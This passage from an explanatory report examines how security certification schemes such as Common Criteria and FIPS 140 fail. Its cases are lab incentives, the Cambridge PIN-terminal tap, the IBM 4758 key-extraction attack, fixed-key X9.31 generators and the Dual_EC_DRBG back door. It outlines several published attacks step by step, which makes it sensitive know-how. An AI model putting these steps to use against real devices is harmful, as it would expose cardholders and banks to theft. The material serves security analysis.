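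For flaws found during an evaluation in Canada's scheme, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2023) require the vendor to apply a patch if one exists. If there is no patch, the preferred solution is to remove the affected function. The vendor may instead disable it and publish a notice, or provide a plan for dealing with the flaw, if the Centre approves. A device could therefore be certified with a known flaw and only a plan to address it.

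The public search cannot find flaws that nobody has published. It can also miss published flaws, because the evaluator has to know which names to search for. An evaluator who does not know that a device contains an outdated TLS library will not look up that library's known flaws. The component list reduces this risk, as does ND iTC's instruction to consider remotely exploitable flaws anywhere in the device, including in functions the vendor made no claims about. However, the evaluator checks the list only against the claimed security functions, so a library used by some other feature could still be missing from it.

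ND iTC concedes that vulnerability analysis is subjective and says that its procedure sets only a minimum. How much further the analysis goes depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. Patel argues that commercial pressure also affects the depth, because the vendor picks the laboratory. This is plausible, but Patel says that vulnerability analysis is the class furthest from Patel's own hands-on work, so the argument rests more on incentives and published cases than on observation. Patel still thinks the search is useful because, if the vendor lists its components honestly, it reliably catches known flaws in libraries and other simple mistakes.

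### Penalty points for laboratories

After testing, NIAP's validators can send the laboratory's evidence back, and they report on its performance to NIST. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-107-2018* (2018) gives the scale for the laboratories' penalty points, which work like those on a driving licence:

| Points | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | Poor project management, such as an outdated schedule |
| 3 | A late or incomplete report, or missing documents |
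| 5 | A security-related problem or an inaccurate description of the product |

A laboratory that reaches the limit of 12 penalty points loses its accreditation for Common Criteria testing until it meets NIST's terms. Three serious errors or four incomplete reports are enough to reach the limit. The system gives laboratories a reason to be careful that does not come from their clients. But reviewers can only penalise what they notice in the evidence, so a laboratory that did the minimum vulnerability search and documented it well would probably receive no points.

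NIAP now publishes more than it did for Windows 2000. Rolf lists the administrator's guide and an assurance activity report, which covers the prescribed tests, alongside the certificate, the Security Target and the validation report. A determined buyer can therefore follow much of the evaluation, but not the confidential part of the vulnerability analysis.

### Seven classes that vendors can prevent

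Patel attributes seven of the nine classes mainly to decisions that a vendor's product team controls, often made long before the laboratory receives the device. The tests are public, so a vendor can prepare for them. Patel's main suggestions are:

| What goes wrong | What the vendor can do |
|---|---|
| The boundary is in the wrong place | Before signing the contract, name who will supply evidence for each component |
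| The product cannot meet the profile | Compare the product with the exact version of the profile, which takes one engineer about a week |
| The device does not do what the vendor claims | Run the laboratory's published tests first |
| The evidence is weak | Describe the software that will ship, and make the device log why it refuses something |
| The cryptography does not match its certificates | List every algorithm and certificate, start the entropy work early and provide a way to export raw noise |
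| Some functions get little testing | Build in ways to start client connections and trigger failures |
| The manual does not work | Have someone who did not write it set up a new device from it |
| The vulnerability analysis is shallow | Disclose all components, check them for known flaws and buy deeper testing separately |
| The device drifts from its certified state | Add a command that reports whether it is still in the evaluated configuration |

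Patel thinks the suggestions only reduce the problem for the last two, because it lies in the model of evaluation itself. A laboratory with a fixed budget cannot promise to find unknown flaws. Vendors release patches that the certificate does not cover, which can force customers to choose between a secure device and a certified one. Administrators also change settings, perhaps to let an old client connect, and nobody is responsible for noticing that the device has left its certified state. Patel considers the status command the most valuable improvement, and notes that cryptographic modules have had similar indicators for years.

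The division is not clean, because vendors did not decide that laboratories should test requirements one at a time. They also cannot fix the entropy problem for virtual devices, which Patel also lists as an open question. Patel concludes that most of these failures are preventable, but seven of the nine classes need not account for most of the failures. If shallow vulnerability analysis is very common and misplaced boundaries are rare, better preparation by vendors would improve security much less than the count suggests.

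### Time and cost

NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), a brochure for agencies and vendors, says testing against profiles is faster, cheaper and more predictable, but gives no figures. The Common Criteria Users Forum, an industry group, estimates in *How long does evaluation take?* that a typical project takes one year, from preparing the product and its documents to the government's certification.

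Under the Canadian scheme, once the laboratory has approved the Security Target and the product is on the public list, the laboratory has two months for the design and entropy work, four and a half for testing and six for the whole evaluation. If it misses a deadline without an extension, the product comes off the list, although the evaluation can continue. These are targets, not measured durations, but with preparation added they fit the forum's estimate of a year. The older figures for EAL2 and EAL4 may not include the same preparation, so it is hard to tell how much time the new approach has saved.

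Cost is even less certain, because Patel's figure of hundreds of thousands of dollars comes from a 2024 study of certified products in general and may not reflect the price for a simple router. Cost was still a complaint in October 2025, when the programme of the annual Common Criteria conference included a talk on the "escalating cost" of Common Criteria (ICCC, 2025).

Ken Hake, a US laboratory manager at atsec, warned in the company's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* that a cheaper evaluation means less work, and so less scrutiny and assurance. That is true if the laboratory saves money by testing less. But in Patel's account, much of the time goes into repeating tests, amending documents and waiting for new firmware, and a well-prepared vendor could avoid some of this without reducing the scrutiny. Patel does not estimate the savings, and vendors without their own security engineers often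 have to pay someone else to do the preparation.

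## Payment terminals and the choice of laboratory

Patel suspects that laboratories search less thoroughly for flaws because the vendor picks and pays them. Researchers at Cambridge made the same complaint in 2008, after they broke into two payment terminals that had passed security evaluations.

The terminals were PIN entry devices, the keypads with card readers on which shoppers type their PINs. In Britain's "Chip and PIN" system, the terminal sends the PIN to the chip on the card, which checks it. The chip sends the terminal the card's details, including a copy of the data on the magnetic strip. British banks had chosen a cheap type of card that could not decrypt a PIN, so both the PIN and the card details passed between card and terminal unencrypted. A criminal who recorded them could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash from machines that did not read chips, such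 as those in the United States.

### A paperclip against a $25,000 requirement

APACS, the British banks' trade association, issued a Protection Profile for these devices in 2003. It required a terminal to resist the addition of "any PIN tapping device" to the keypad or card reader, either by detecting it with high probability or by responding automatically. Visa ran its own approval scheme, in which a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions:

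- Defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal.
- A PIN-stealing bug would not escape detection.
- Inserting such a bug would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting it would cost more than $25,000.

The researchers bought two models online for less than $20 each, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Visa had approved both, and the Ingenico had also passed APACS's evaluation. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, report that neither model met any of Visa's four conditions and that the Ingenico also failed the profile's requirement. (Anderson and Fuloria later attributed the $25,000 figure to the Protection Profile, but it is Visa's.)

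The Ingenico had a switch that detected anyone opening the case, a mesh of sensors covering a whole layer of the circuit board to stop drilling from the rear, and resin and a second mesh around the processor. But any user could open a compartment in the back for optional expansion cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a small hole in the compartment's wall and onto a contact that carried the payment card's data. The tap left no marks on the outside, and the compartment had room for a recorder. The Dione had no such compartment, so the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole in the back and inserted a needle.

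With practice, attaching the tap took minutes. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) wrote in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a summary for the public, that the equipment for recording and analysing transactions cost a couple of hundred pounds. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight* and captured a journalist's card details and PIN, with the consent of the journalist and the shop's owner. According to Murdoch and colleagues, criminals had used similar attacks on the same terminal before the research was published.

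Both terminals protected the banks' cryptographic keys fairly well but customers' PINs badly. Drimer and colleagues blame this partly on the size of the system. The core specifications for chip cards ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and no single document specified which parts of the terminal had to protect what. An insider who had worked on a similar product told them that each component met or exceeded good industry practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how it fitted into the system.

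The laboratories' share of the blame is harder to judge. The researchers also described an attack they had not yet built, in which a thin, flexible circuit inside the card slot transmits the data passing between card and terminal. They doubted that any small, cheap terminal could resist it, so the laboratories may have had to test against requirements that no product could meet. Still, a laboratory in that position could have reported that the product failed. An evaluator could also have found the paperclip attack without inventing anything new, by looking into the compartment and checking what the exposed contacts carried.

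### "Evaluated" but not "certified"

In November 2007 the researchers sent a draft of their paper to five organisations. They asked for the evaluation reports, and whether the terminals would keep their approval and the laboratories their licences. With the broadcast approaching in February 2008, some of the five gave substantive answers:

| Organisation | Role | Response |
|---|---|---|
| APACS | Approved the Ingenico terminal | Refused to name the laboratory or release the report, and kept the terminal in use |
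| Visa | Approved both terminals | Did not acknowledge the draft |
| Ingenico | Made the i3300 | Did not answer the questions |
| Verifone | Owned the Dione range by then | Referred responsibility to APACS, Visa and GCHQ |
| GCHQ | The intelligence agency that ran the UK's Common Criteria certification | Said that the Ingenico had been through evaluation but not certification |

APACS denied that the evaluations were defective. It said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler methods, and that the few known cases in Britain had been discovered quickly. The researchers replied that defendants in two ongoing criminal cases were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. APACS also said it knew of no credible evaluation process, in security or any other field, that made its reports public. GCHQ told the researchers that the agreement between Common Criteria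 countries requires reports on certified products to be published, though in practice this covers only the short certification report.

The two answers conflict because the Ingenico terminal had been evaluated but not certified. A laboratory with a Common Criteria licence had evaluated it against the profile. Certification would also have required a certification body to review that work and issue a certificate. Instead, APACS itself approved the terminal on the basis of the confidential report.

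Few people outside the industry would have noticed the difference between "evaluated" and "certified". The official Common Criteria website listed its certified products under the heading "List of evaluated products". The Protection Profile itself was part of the UK scheme from July 2003 to March 2013, according to sec-certs' *APACS PIN Entry Device, Version 1.37*, so a buyer who looked it up would have found a genuine Common Criteria document. GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification and let anyone call a product "Common Criteria evaluated". According to Murdoch and colleagues, some vendors went further and called such terminals certified. In one court case over a disputed payment, the banking industry's expert witnesses relied on a terminal being "certified".

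The arrangement also protected the laboratory. APACS said that any decision about the laboratory's licence was up to the certification body that had issued it, but would not say which country that body was in. As far as the researchers could tell, no certification body knew of the evaluation, so none knew of any reason to discipline the laboratory.

The case is therefore limited evidence about Common Criteria. It shows that a licensed laboratory can pass a terminal with an obvious flaw when no government body reads its report, but not that a government reviewer would also have missed the flaw. Visa's scheme is a closer test of outside review, because Visa chose which laboratories could take part and gave the approval itself. It approved both terminals but never explained what its reviewers had seen. Government certification of payment hardware was at least possible, since CESG's *Common Criteria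 Certification Report No. CRP293* (2016), from GCHQ's certification body, covers what appear to be a card reader and a keypad.

### Who chooses and who loses

Anderson and Fuloria explain the failure with economics. Certification exists because sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Their example is George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which half of the cars are worth $2,000 and half $1,000. If buyers cannot tell them apart and offer $1,500, the owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the price falls towards $1,000. A certificate can solve this problem, but only if it costs the maker of a good product less than the maker of a bad one. If a lenient laboratory will pass the bad product for the same fee, buyers cannot use the certificate to tell the two products apart.

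A vendor has good reasons to look for a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complained of losing business as a result. Those laboratories had an interest in saying so, since a company that loses contracts would rather blame its high standards than its prices or service. But their complaint is also what one would expect if vendors did choose lenient laboratories.

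The people harmed by a bad certificate have no say in the choice of laboratory. Shops bought their terminals from a list that the banks had approved, and many banks offered only one make. When a criminal copied a card, the bank often accused the cardholder of carelessness or even fraud, and cited the security of the system as evidence. Drimer and colleagues estimate that British banks saved perhaps $1 per card on 70 million accounts by choosing cards that could not handle encrypted PINs. This saving of about $70 million gave the banks a financial incentive to believe that terminals could protect the PIN.

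Ingenico may not have picked the laboratory, since Anderson and Fuloria describe APACS as the sponsor of the evaluations. If APACS chose it, the case is poor evidence that vendors shop for easy laboratories. It is better evidence for the broader claim that whoever commissions the test should pay when the product fails.

For comparison, Underwriters' Laboratories, founded in the United States in 1894, began by testing products such as fire doors for insurers, who had reason to want strict tests because they had to pay if a building burned down. Yet even a laboratory with good incentives can run the wrong test. Its standard for high-security locks required them to resist picking for a set time but ignored "bumping", in which a burglar taps a specially cut key to jolt the pins open. Anderson and Fuloria say that the manufacturers had in effect written the standard.

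For industrial control systems, the two authors preferred competing private certifiers to Common Criteria, because the companies that own power stations or refineries, unlike cardholders, bear the cost of a failure and know enough to judge the certifier's work.

### When leniency would pay

Governments try to offset the conflict of interest by threatening to revoke a laboratory's licence. How well this works depends on the size and likelihood of the penalty, as the simple calculation below illustrates with invented dollar amounts.

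Suppose that a laboratory can earn an extra $100,000 a year by being lenient, because more vendors choose it. If it loses its licence, it also loses $5 million of future profit. Let *p* be the amount by which leniency raises the yearly chance of losing the licence. The expected cost of leniency is then *p* × $5 million a year, and leniency pays whenever this is less than $100,000:

*p* < $100,000 / $5,000,000 = 2 percent a year

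If the chance is 1 percent, the lenient laboratory expects to lose $50,000 a year and comes out $50,000 ahead. If the chance is 4 percent, it expects to lose $200,000, so it would do better to be strict.

A laboratory loses its licence only if someone finds a serious flaw that the laboratory should have caught, connects the flaw to the laboratory, and persuades the authority to act. If the chance of such a discovery is 10 percent a year and the authority revokes the licence in one case out of ten, *p* is 1 percent. For the laboratory that tested the Ingenico terminal, *p* was close to zero because APACS kept the laboratory's name secret.

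The threshold also depends on what the laboratory stands to lose:

| Sanction | Cost to the laboratory | Leniency pays if the yearly chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of licence, established laboratory | $5 million | 2 percent |
| Loss of licence, small laboratory | $1 million | 10 percent |
| Temporary suspension | $500,000 | 20 percent |

An established laboratory may well expect many more years of business. In Germany, three laboratories have held recognition since 1992 or 1993, according to the *List of CC (Common Criteria)/ITSEC (Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria) testing laboratories* kept by BSI, the federal information security agency. A suspension has to be much more likely than a revocation to have the same effect, but an authority may also be much more willing to impose one.

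The calculation leaves out professional pride, legal liability and the chance that a strict laboratory attracts vendors who want real scrutiny. It also treats the laboratory as one decision-maker, although an evaluator who skips a test when busy is probably not thinking about the value of the licence.

### Has any laboratory lost its licence?

In 2009, Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, despite flaws found in evaluated products. They suggested that the authorities revoke a licence from time to time as a warning to the other laboratories. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of no case in 2012. Both statements come from critics who followed the schemes closely, not from an official count, and an authority may have suspended or revoked a licence since then.

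If the critics had missed no revocations, the risk of revocation was probably low. If the true rate were 2 percent a year, the chance of seeing none in 150 laboratory-years would be only about 5 percent. The US scheme alone would reach that total in 15 years with the ten laboratories it had in 2006. But this risk is an average across all laboratories, and a lenient one could face a higher risk than its careful competitors.

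Authorities have reasons to avoid revocation. It casts doubt on every certificate based on the laboratory's work, including those the authority issued. Drimer and colleagues add that a government may not want to drive evaluation business abroad.

Current rules offer milder options. ANSSI's *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2025) sets out how the French cybersecurity agency supervises its laboratories. A new laboratory first completes a pilot evaluation under closer oversight than usual, and the licence then lasts two years. If the agency finds that a laboratory has broken a condition, the following steps apply:

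1. The agency issues a deviation report, and the laboratory has one month to agree a plan of correction or show that the finding is wrong.
2. If the problem is critical, such as a loss of technical expertise, the agency places the laboratory under surveillance once it has approved the plan. It tells nobody else.
3. If the laboratory offers no acceptable plan or does not correct the problem in time, the agency can suspend the licence. It announces this on its website, and the laboratory may not start new evaluations.
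4. If the cause of the suspension remains, the agency can withdraw the licence.

These steps let the agency punish a laboratory without destroying its business, but they may still be lenient on one that misses a flaw. ANSSI treats a single failure to consider the state of the art as non-critical, unless it recurs or goes uncorrected. A laboratory that overlooked one exposed contact in one terminal could therefore expect a deviation report but no public notice. Because surveillance is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often the agency uses it, if ever. Germany's BSI publishes the status (valid, restricted, suspended or withdrawn) of the laboratories it has notified under European rules.

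### Review and reputation

The other main safeguard is the certification body's review of each evaluation. GCHQ told the Cambridge researchers that its direct involvement in every certification countered any race to the bottom. This is partly convincing, because vendors want speed and a laboratory whose reports reviewers keep sending back will be slow. Review can therefore discourage careless work even if no laboratory ever loses its licence, and the US penalty points add to the pressure. But if a report on the Ingenico had not mentioned the compartment, the omission would not have made the report look worse to a reviewer.

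The reviewer can also be a private company. atsec's *Common Criteria Product Certification* says that the company, which also runs evaluation laboratories, operates a private certification body in Sweden under the supervision of the national accreditation body. GCHQ, however, assumed in its argument that the reviewer had no commercial stake in the result.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard for laboratories than for vendors. In 2006 Shell withdrew chip-card terminals from its British fuel stations after criminals had tampered with some of them, and the supplier, Trintech, sold its terminal business that year. Shell could punish the supplier because it knew whose terminals had failed. A buyer of a certified product can usually find the laboratory's name in the public report but has little reason to look, since every laboratory's work leads to the same certificate. Anderson and Fuloria compare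 this with English school-leaving exams, which competing companies sell to schools. Schools pick the exams they think easiest, and universities do not want to treat one company's grades differently from another's.

### Shopping between laboratories and countries

**Laboratory shopping** is a vendor's choice of the laboratory or national scheme it expects to be most lenient, fastest or cheapest. The clearest reported case involves a government and dates from the late 1990s, when European countries were arguing over standards for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Britain and Germany objected that the French proposals were insecure and would favour French suppliers. The French side then wrote a Protection Profile that suited its industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could now oppose the profile only by challenging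 a laboratory it had licensed. According to Anderson and Fuloria, it gave way, and road safety suffered to some extent.

They also describe Iceland's national medical database, whose promoters chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate the security claims. The claims covered passwords and audit logs but not the harder problem of stopping users from inferring private facts by combining several permitted queries. Anderson had written comments on these claims in 2001, so this account, like the tachograph story, comes from a critic. Both accounts describe a particular choice of laboratory and what followed from it, which makes them stronger evidence than a general complaint about lost business, but neither shows how often vendors choose laboratories this way.

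Vendors have also said directly that they compare national schemes. Hake's survey of vendors for atsec describes companies that collect the policies of several schemes and weigh the time each takes, because a late certificate delays sales. One vendor obtained two certificates from a single evaluation, since one scheme demanded exact conformance to a profile and the other let the vendor claim more. Another took a harder route than it needed to because its customers asked for a particular assurance level. Vendors also felt that, in practice, buyers accepted only the US rules. These companies were shopping mainly for speed and for a certificate that their customers would accept. Shopping can even lead a vendor to a stricter scheme when its customers insist on a demanding certificate.

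Vendors can also combine laboratories and certification bodies from different countries. The Dutch certification body TrustCB lists German, French and Dutch laboratories among those it licenses for its various schemes. A vendor could use this choice to find a specialist for an unusual product or to avoid a strict reviewer. Distinguishing the two would require knowing whether vendors change laboratories after a difficult evaluation, and whether products evaluated by the new laboratories later turn out to have more flaws.

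### Paying people to find the laboratory's mistakes

Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be entirely free to choose the laboratory when other people must rely on the result. Drimer and colleagues would leave that choice to manufacturers but reward anyone who finds and responsibly discloses a flaw in an evaluated product on which the public has to rely. The reward would be $10,000 at EAL3 and $100,000 at EAL4. The certification body would pay it, so a careless laboratory would cost its own regulator money.

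In the calculation above, the reward would make discovery more likely and give the authority a reason to act on it. More than 200 types of PIN entry device had been on sale in Europe by 2008, and the Cambridge study was the first open evaluation of any of them, so there was room for more discovery. But no laboratory finds every flaw, so the certification body would also have to pay for flaws that careful laboratories missed. The researchers suggest that the body could require vendors to post bonds, which would pass at least some of the cost back to the companies that chose the laboratory.

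## The IBM 4758 and random number generators: validated modules that failed

The laboratory that passed the Ingenico terminal missed a flaw that the Protection Profile required it to look for. Under FIPS 140, a laboratory can do everything the standard requires and still pass an insecure module, because the flaw may lie outside the boundary the vendor drew around the module, or the standard may allow it.

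### A tamper-proof card with unexamined software

The IBM 4758 was a plug-in card that banks used to hold the cryptographic keys for their cash machines. NIST's *Certificate #35* (1998) records that it passed at level 4, the highest in FIPS 140. A membrane surrounded the electronics, and if anyone pierced it, the card erased its secrets almost instantly.

Every FIPS 140 vendor publishes a security policy, a document that describes the module and its rules. In the policy for the 4758, IBM (1998) divided the card's software into four layers:

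| Layer | Contents | Part of the validated module? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Permanent start-up code and self-tests | Yes |
| 1 | Rewritable start-up code, which controls what other software the card loads | Yes |
| 2 | Operating system | No |
| 3 | Application, such as IBM's banking software | No |

IBM stated this limit in the module's name on the certificate, which ends with "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1". Miniboot is the start-up code. IBM wanted customers to build their own applications on the card, from postal meters to media distribution, and to have each one validated on top of the secure base. That was reasonable for a general-purpose card. But a bank that ran IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), had a level 4 certificate for the card and none for the program that controlled which keys could leave the card. NIST's *IBM 4758-002 PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor*,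 the certificate for a later model, has the same boundary.

### The two halves of a triple-DES key

The CCA's main purpose was to stop any one employee from learning an important key. When a bank sent a new key to a branch, its central 4758 printed two key parts, and two security officers each carried one to the branch and typed it in. The branch's card combined the parts with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. Neither officer could work out the key from one part. The CCA let a key leave the card only if it was encrypted under an "exporter key" that was supposed to be just as secret.

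Most of these keys were for triple DES, a stronger version of the older DES cipher. DES keys have 56 bits, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Triple DES uses two such keys, K1 and K2, as the left and right halves of a 112-bit key. It encrypts data with K1, decrypts the result with K2, and encrypts again with K1:

C = E<sub>K1</sub>(D<sub>K2</sub>(E<sub>K1</sub>(P)))

If the two halves of a triple-DES key are equal, the decryption cancels the first encryption, and only a single DES encryption remains. The designers wanted this so that new equipment could work with old, but it also makes such a key no harder to crack than a DES key.

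The CCA did not record which left half belonged to which right half, as Bond (2001), in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, pointed out. An insider could therefore take halves from two weak keys and join them into a key that looked strong. Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, put the attack into practice, and describe it in University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. In outline, it works like this:

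1. The insider has the card create an unknown DES key and make 16,384 variants of it, by combining it with each number from 0 to 16,383. The card encrypts the value zero under each variant.
2. Away from the card, a cracking machine tries one DES key after another until it finds one that produces any of the 16,384 results. The insider knows how the variants differ, so one of them reveals the rest.
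3. The insider has the card make 16,384 variants of a triple-DES exporter key with equal halves. An exporter key can encrypt only other keys, so the card exports a DES key that the insider can now work out under each variant. The machine then cracks one variant as before.
4. The insider joins the left half of one variant to the right half of another. This makes a triple-DES key with different halves, both of which the insider knows.
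5. The card exports the bank's keys under the new key, and the insider decrypts them.

The large number of variants makes the search practical. DES has 2<sup>56</sup> possible keys, but each trial can match any of 2<sup>14</sup> (16,384) results, so finding a match takes about 2<sup>56</sup> / 2<sup>14</sup> = 2<sup>42</sup> (4.4 trillion) trials on average. That took about 25 hours on a standard $995 circuit board. The whole attack needed 20 minutes alone with the card, permission to combine key parts, and about two days of cracking. Keys the bank had marked as non-exportable took some extra work.

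Clayton and Bond were after a key that banks use to calculate PINs. According to *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design*, which describes the attack in a simulated bank, anyone with the key can calculate a customer's PIN from the account number on the front of the card. An outsider could not have carried out the attack, but a dishonest employee could have done it alone, which the CCA was supposed to prevent. The tamper protection held throughout, and according to the University of Cambridge pages, nobody knew of a physical attack that would reach the keys.

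IBM released a corrected version of the CCA in February 2002. It let banks give the final check of a new key to someone who could not alter that key, and it stopped the card from exporting a full-strength key under a key with equal halves. It also fixed some coding errors unrelated to the attack. Clayton and Bond presumed that IBM found these errors because the publicity led it to examine the code more closely.

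A FIPS 140 validation of the CCA might have found some of those coding errors too. It would probably have missed Bond's attack, since the CCA used its ciphers correctly and each command did what IBM intended. The attack used the commands in an order that nobody had considered. Bond found a similar problem in a copy of the Visa Security Module, another device for protecting PINs. The device treated PIN keys and cash machine keys as the same type, so an ordinary user could enter an account number as if it were a key, have the device encrypt it under a PIN key, and obtain the customer's PIN.

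### Ware's three certifications

Ware's 1970 task force defined its three kinds of certification in passages that Murdoch and colleagues quote:

- **Design certification** establishes that the safeguards in a system's hardware and software work as intended, and that together they protect the information adequately.
- **Installation certification** establishes that the safeguards are present and working at a particular site, including on its communication lines. It also covers the site's procedures and management.
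- **Recertification** repeats some of this work periodically, as circumstances require.

The 4758's FIPS 140 validation was a design certification for part of a system. Ware's version of design certification would have included the CCA, because it asks whether all the safeguards are adequate together. The task force was wary of combining certified and uncertified parts, and doubted that tests could show that the boundary between them would hold. Murdoch and colleagues say there is still no general method for doing this.

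Installation certification might have stopped the attack even if the inspectors had never heard of it. They could have asked who was allowed to combine key parts and whether that person could spend 20 minutes alone with the card. Bond noted that a bank could block a related attack with the right access settings and strict procedures for entering keys, but that IBM's manual did not explain what those procedures should be. After 2001, recertification could have forced banks to install the corrected CCA.

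Inspecting every bank branch would have cost far more than testing one model of card. Ware's task force was thinking of military computers, where a single agency was responsible for each machine. The closest equivalents to such an agency in payments are the card schemes. Visa and MasterCard run certifications that include some installation tests, but they don't publish the processes or the results.

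### Bootloaders in current modules

IBM had its start-up code validated but not the application. *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a July 2026 post by Hurst on the blog Unmitigated Risk, describes the opposite gap in some current modules. Hurst compiled a database of FIPS 140-3 certificates and security policies and found that validated modules often depend on bootloaders (programs that start a device and load its main software), update tools and operating systems outside the validated boundary.

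Several modules use a version of U-Boot, an open-source bootloader, and in some it helps to check the firmware's signature before running it. To do this, U-Boot must read the firmware file, work out which parts the signature covers, calculate their digest, verify the signature and decide what to run. Only calculating the digest and verifying the signature involve cryptography. Researchers at the security company Binarly recently found flaws in the code around these two steps, where an attacker may control the data that U-Boot reads.

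Hurst, who discloses being an adviser to Binarly, gives no counts and does not show that any validated module is vulnerable. The public record could not settle that question. One security policy identifies its bootloader as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03", but a buyer can't tell from this label which version of U-Boot the vendor copied, what it changed, or whether it added later fixes. Outsiders can rarely examine the firmware of the devices that hold keys for banks and governments, and vendors often encrypt it. Hurst therefore suggests using the security policy to decide what to ask the vendor.

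### A random number generator that depends on one key

A module with a perfectly drawn boundary can still be insecure if the standard allows something unsafe inside it. The best-documented example is ANSI X9.31, a random number generator that first appeared in a 1985 standard for the financial industry. The US government approved versions of it from 1992 until 2016.

A module usually collects a small amount of true randomness and uses an algorithm to stretch it into as many random-looking numbers as it needs. It makes its encryption keys from these numbers, so anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. X9.31 does the stretching with a block cipher such as AES. It has a cipher key K, which never changes, and a secret value V, which changes at every step. It also uses the current time T. At each step it calculates an intermediate value I, an output R and a new V:

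I = E<sub>K</sub>(T)

R = E<sub>K</sub>(I ⊕ V)

V<sub>new</sub> = E<sub>K</sub>(R ⊕ I)

Here E<sub>K</sub> means encryption with K, and ⊕ is XOR. The output looks random to anyone who does not know K.

Suppose that an attacker does know K and sees two outputs in a row, R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>. The attacker can calculate the value that V had between them in two ways, once from each output:

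V = E<sub>K</sub>(R<sub>1</sub> ⊕ E<sub>K</sub>(T<sub>1</sub>))

V = D<sub>K</sub>(R<sub>2</sub>) ⊕ E<sub>K</sub>(T<sub>2</sub>)

D<sub>K</sub> means decryption with K. Only the two times are unknown, so the attacker tries likely times until both calculations give the same V. The attacker can then run the generator forwards or backwards, guessing only the time at each step. The guessing does not take long, because a second contains only a million microseconds.

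Four cryptographers described this weakness in 1998. One of them recalled the warning in *Attack on Old ANSI Random Number Generator* (Schneier, 2017), after other researchers found the flaw in real products almost 20 years later. In the meantime, NIST had published a version of the generator for AES. Its specification gave the length of K and reserved K for generating random numbers, but did not say how to choose it. A vendor could put the same K in every device it sold, and anyone who bought one device could extract K and attack the others.

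### Twelve vendors with a fixed key

To find out whether vendors had done this, Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, read the security policies of products validated with X9.31. They studied 682 certificates from 288 vendors:

| What the vendor's documents indicated about K | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 |
| The device or its user generates K in an apparently safe way | 149 |
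| K is fixed, so the product may be open to attack | 12 |

The 12 vendors had 40 product lines between them. Some vendors were open about the key. Cisco's policy for its Aironet wireless equipment described it as "statically stored in the code", and DeltaCrypt's as "Hard Coded".

The number of vulnerable vendors could be lower than 12. BeCrypt told the researchers that its fixed key was only for self-tests, and Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory, where an attacker would have trouble reaching it. The number could also be higher, because some of the 127 vendors that did not mention the key may have used a fixed one.

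The researchers could obtain the software of only one of the 12, Fortinet, which makes firewalls and VPN gateways. Fortinet stated in its policy that the key was "generated external to the module". In both copies they examined of version 4 of its operating system, FortiOS, K was the sample key from NIST's test documents. With this key, they recovered the generator's state from a VPN connection in under a second on 12 processor cores, by trying up to about 67 million combinations of times. They then worked out the connection's encryption keys within a few more seconds and decrypted the traffic on their own FortiGate device.

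A 2017 Internet scan found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices. The researchers recovered VPN keys from only a handful of these, but many VPN gateways do not respond to unknown hosts, and the scan could not count devices inside company networks.

Reading the documents exposed the flaw. Testing the generator's output would have missed it, because the numbers look equally random whether or not K is secret. Cohney and colleagues argue that the laboratories should have noticed the flaw, and NIST gave them three explanations: vendors pay the laboratories, some laboratory staff lack the skills, and the workload is heavy.

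The first explanation fits the incentives in the payment terminal case, but X9.31 is weak evidence for it. The standard did not forbid a fixed key, so even a strict laboratory might have had no grounds to fail a module that used one. Government reviewers also certified these modules, and vendors do not pay them to be lenient.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

With Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspected flaw was in the algorithm itself. NIST had standardised it as one of four approved generators, although it was slower than the others and its output was less random (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, *Dual EC*, 2015). It uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Anyone who chose them knowing a number d such that P = dQ could predict all later output after seeing 32 bytes. In 2013, press reports on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that NSA had planted such a back door, though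 Cohney and colleagues say there is no way to verify this. The standard let vendors generate their own constants, but a clause quoted in Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) required them to use NIST's for FIPS 140-2 certification. Steve Marquess of OpenSSL, an open-source cryptographic library, asked the project's laboratory whether OpenSSL had any choice, and the laboratory correctly said it did not.

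### Flaws that came from the tests

Self-tests required by FIPS 140 weakened the YubiKey FIPS Series, small USB devices that people use to log in and sign documents. A module must run these tests whenever it powers up. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) explains that two firmware versions left predictable data from the tests in the memory that held random values, and the first operations after power-up used this data. For ECDSA, a common digital signature method, up to 80 of the 256 bits in a number that must stay secret were predictable, and an attacker who collected several such signatures could have reconstructed the private key. For RSA keys, up to 80 of at least 2,048 bits were predictable, which Yubico did not think made an attack practical. The company's other products did not have the flaw, so in this respect customers were safer with an uncertified YubiKey. Yubico found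 the problem itself in March 2019, released corrected firmware in April and replaced affected devices. The affected versions lost their certification.

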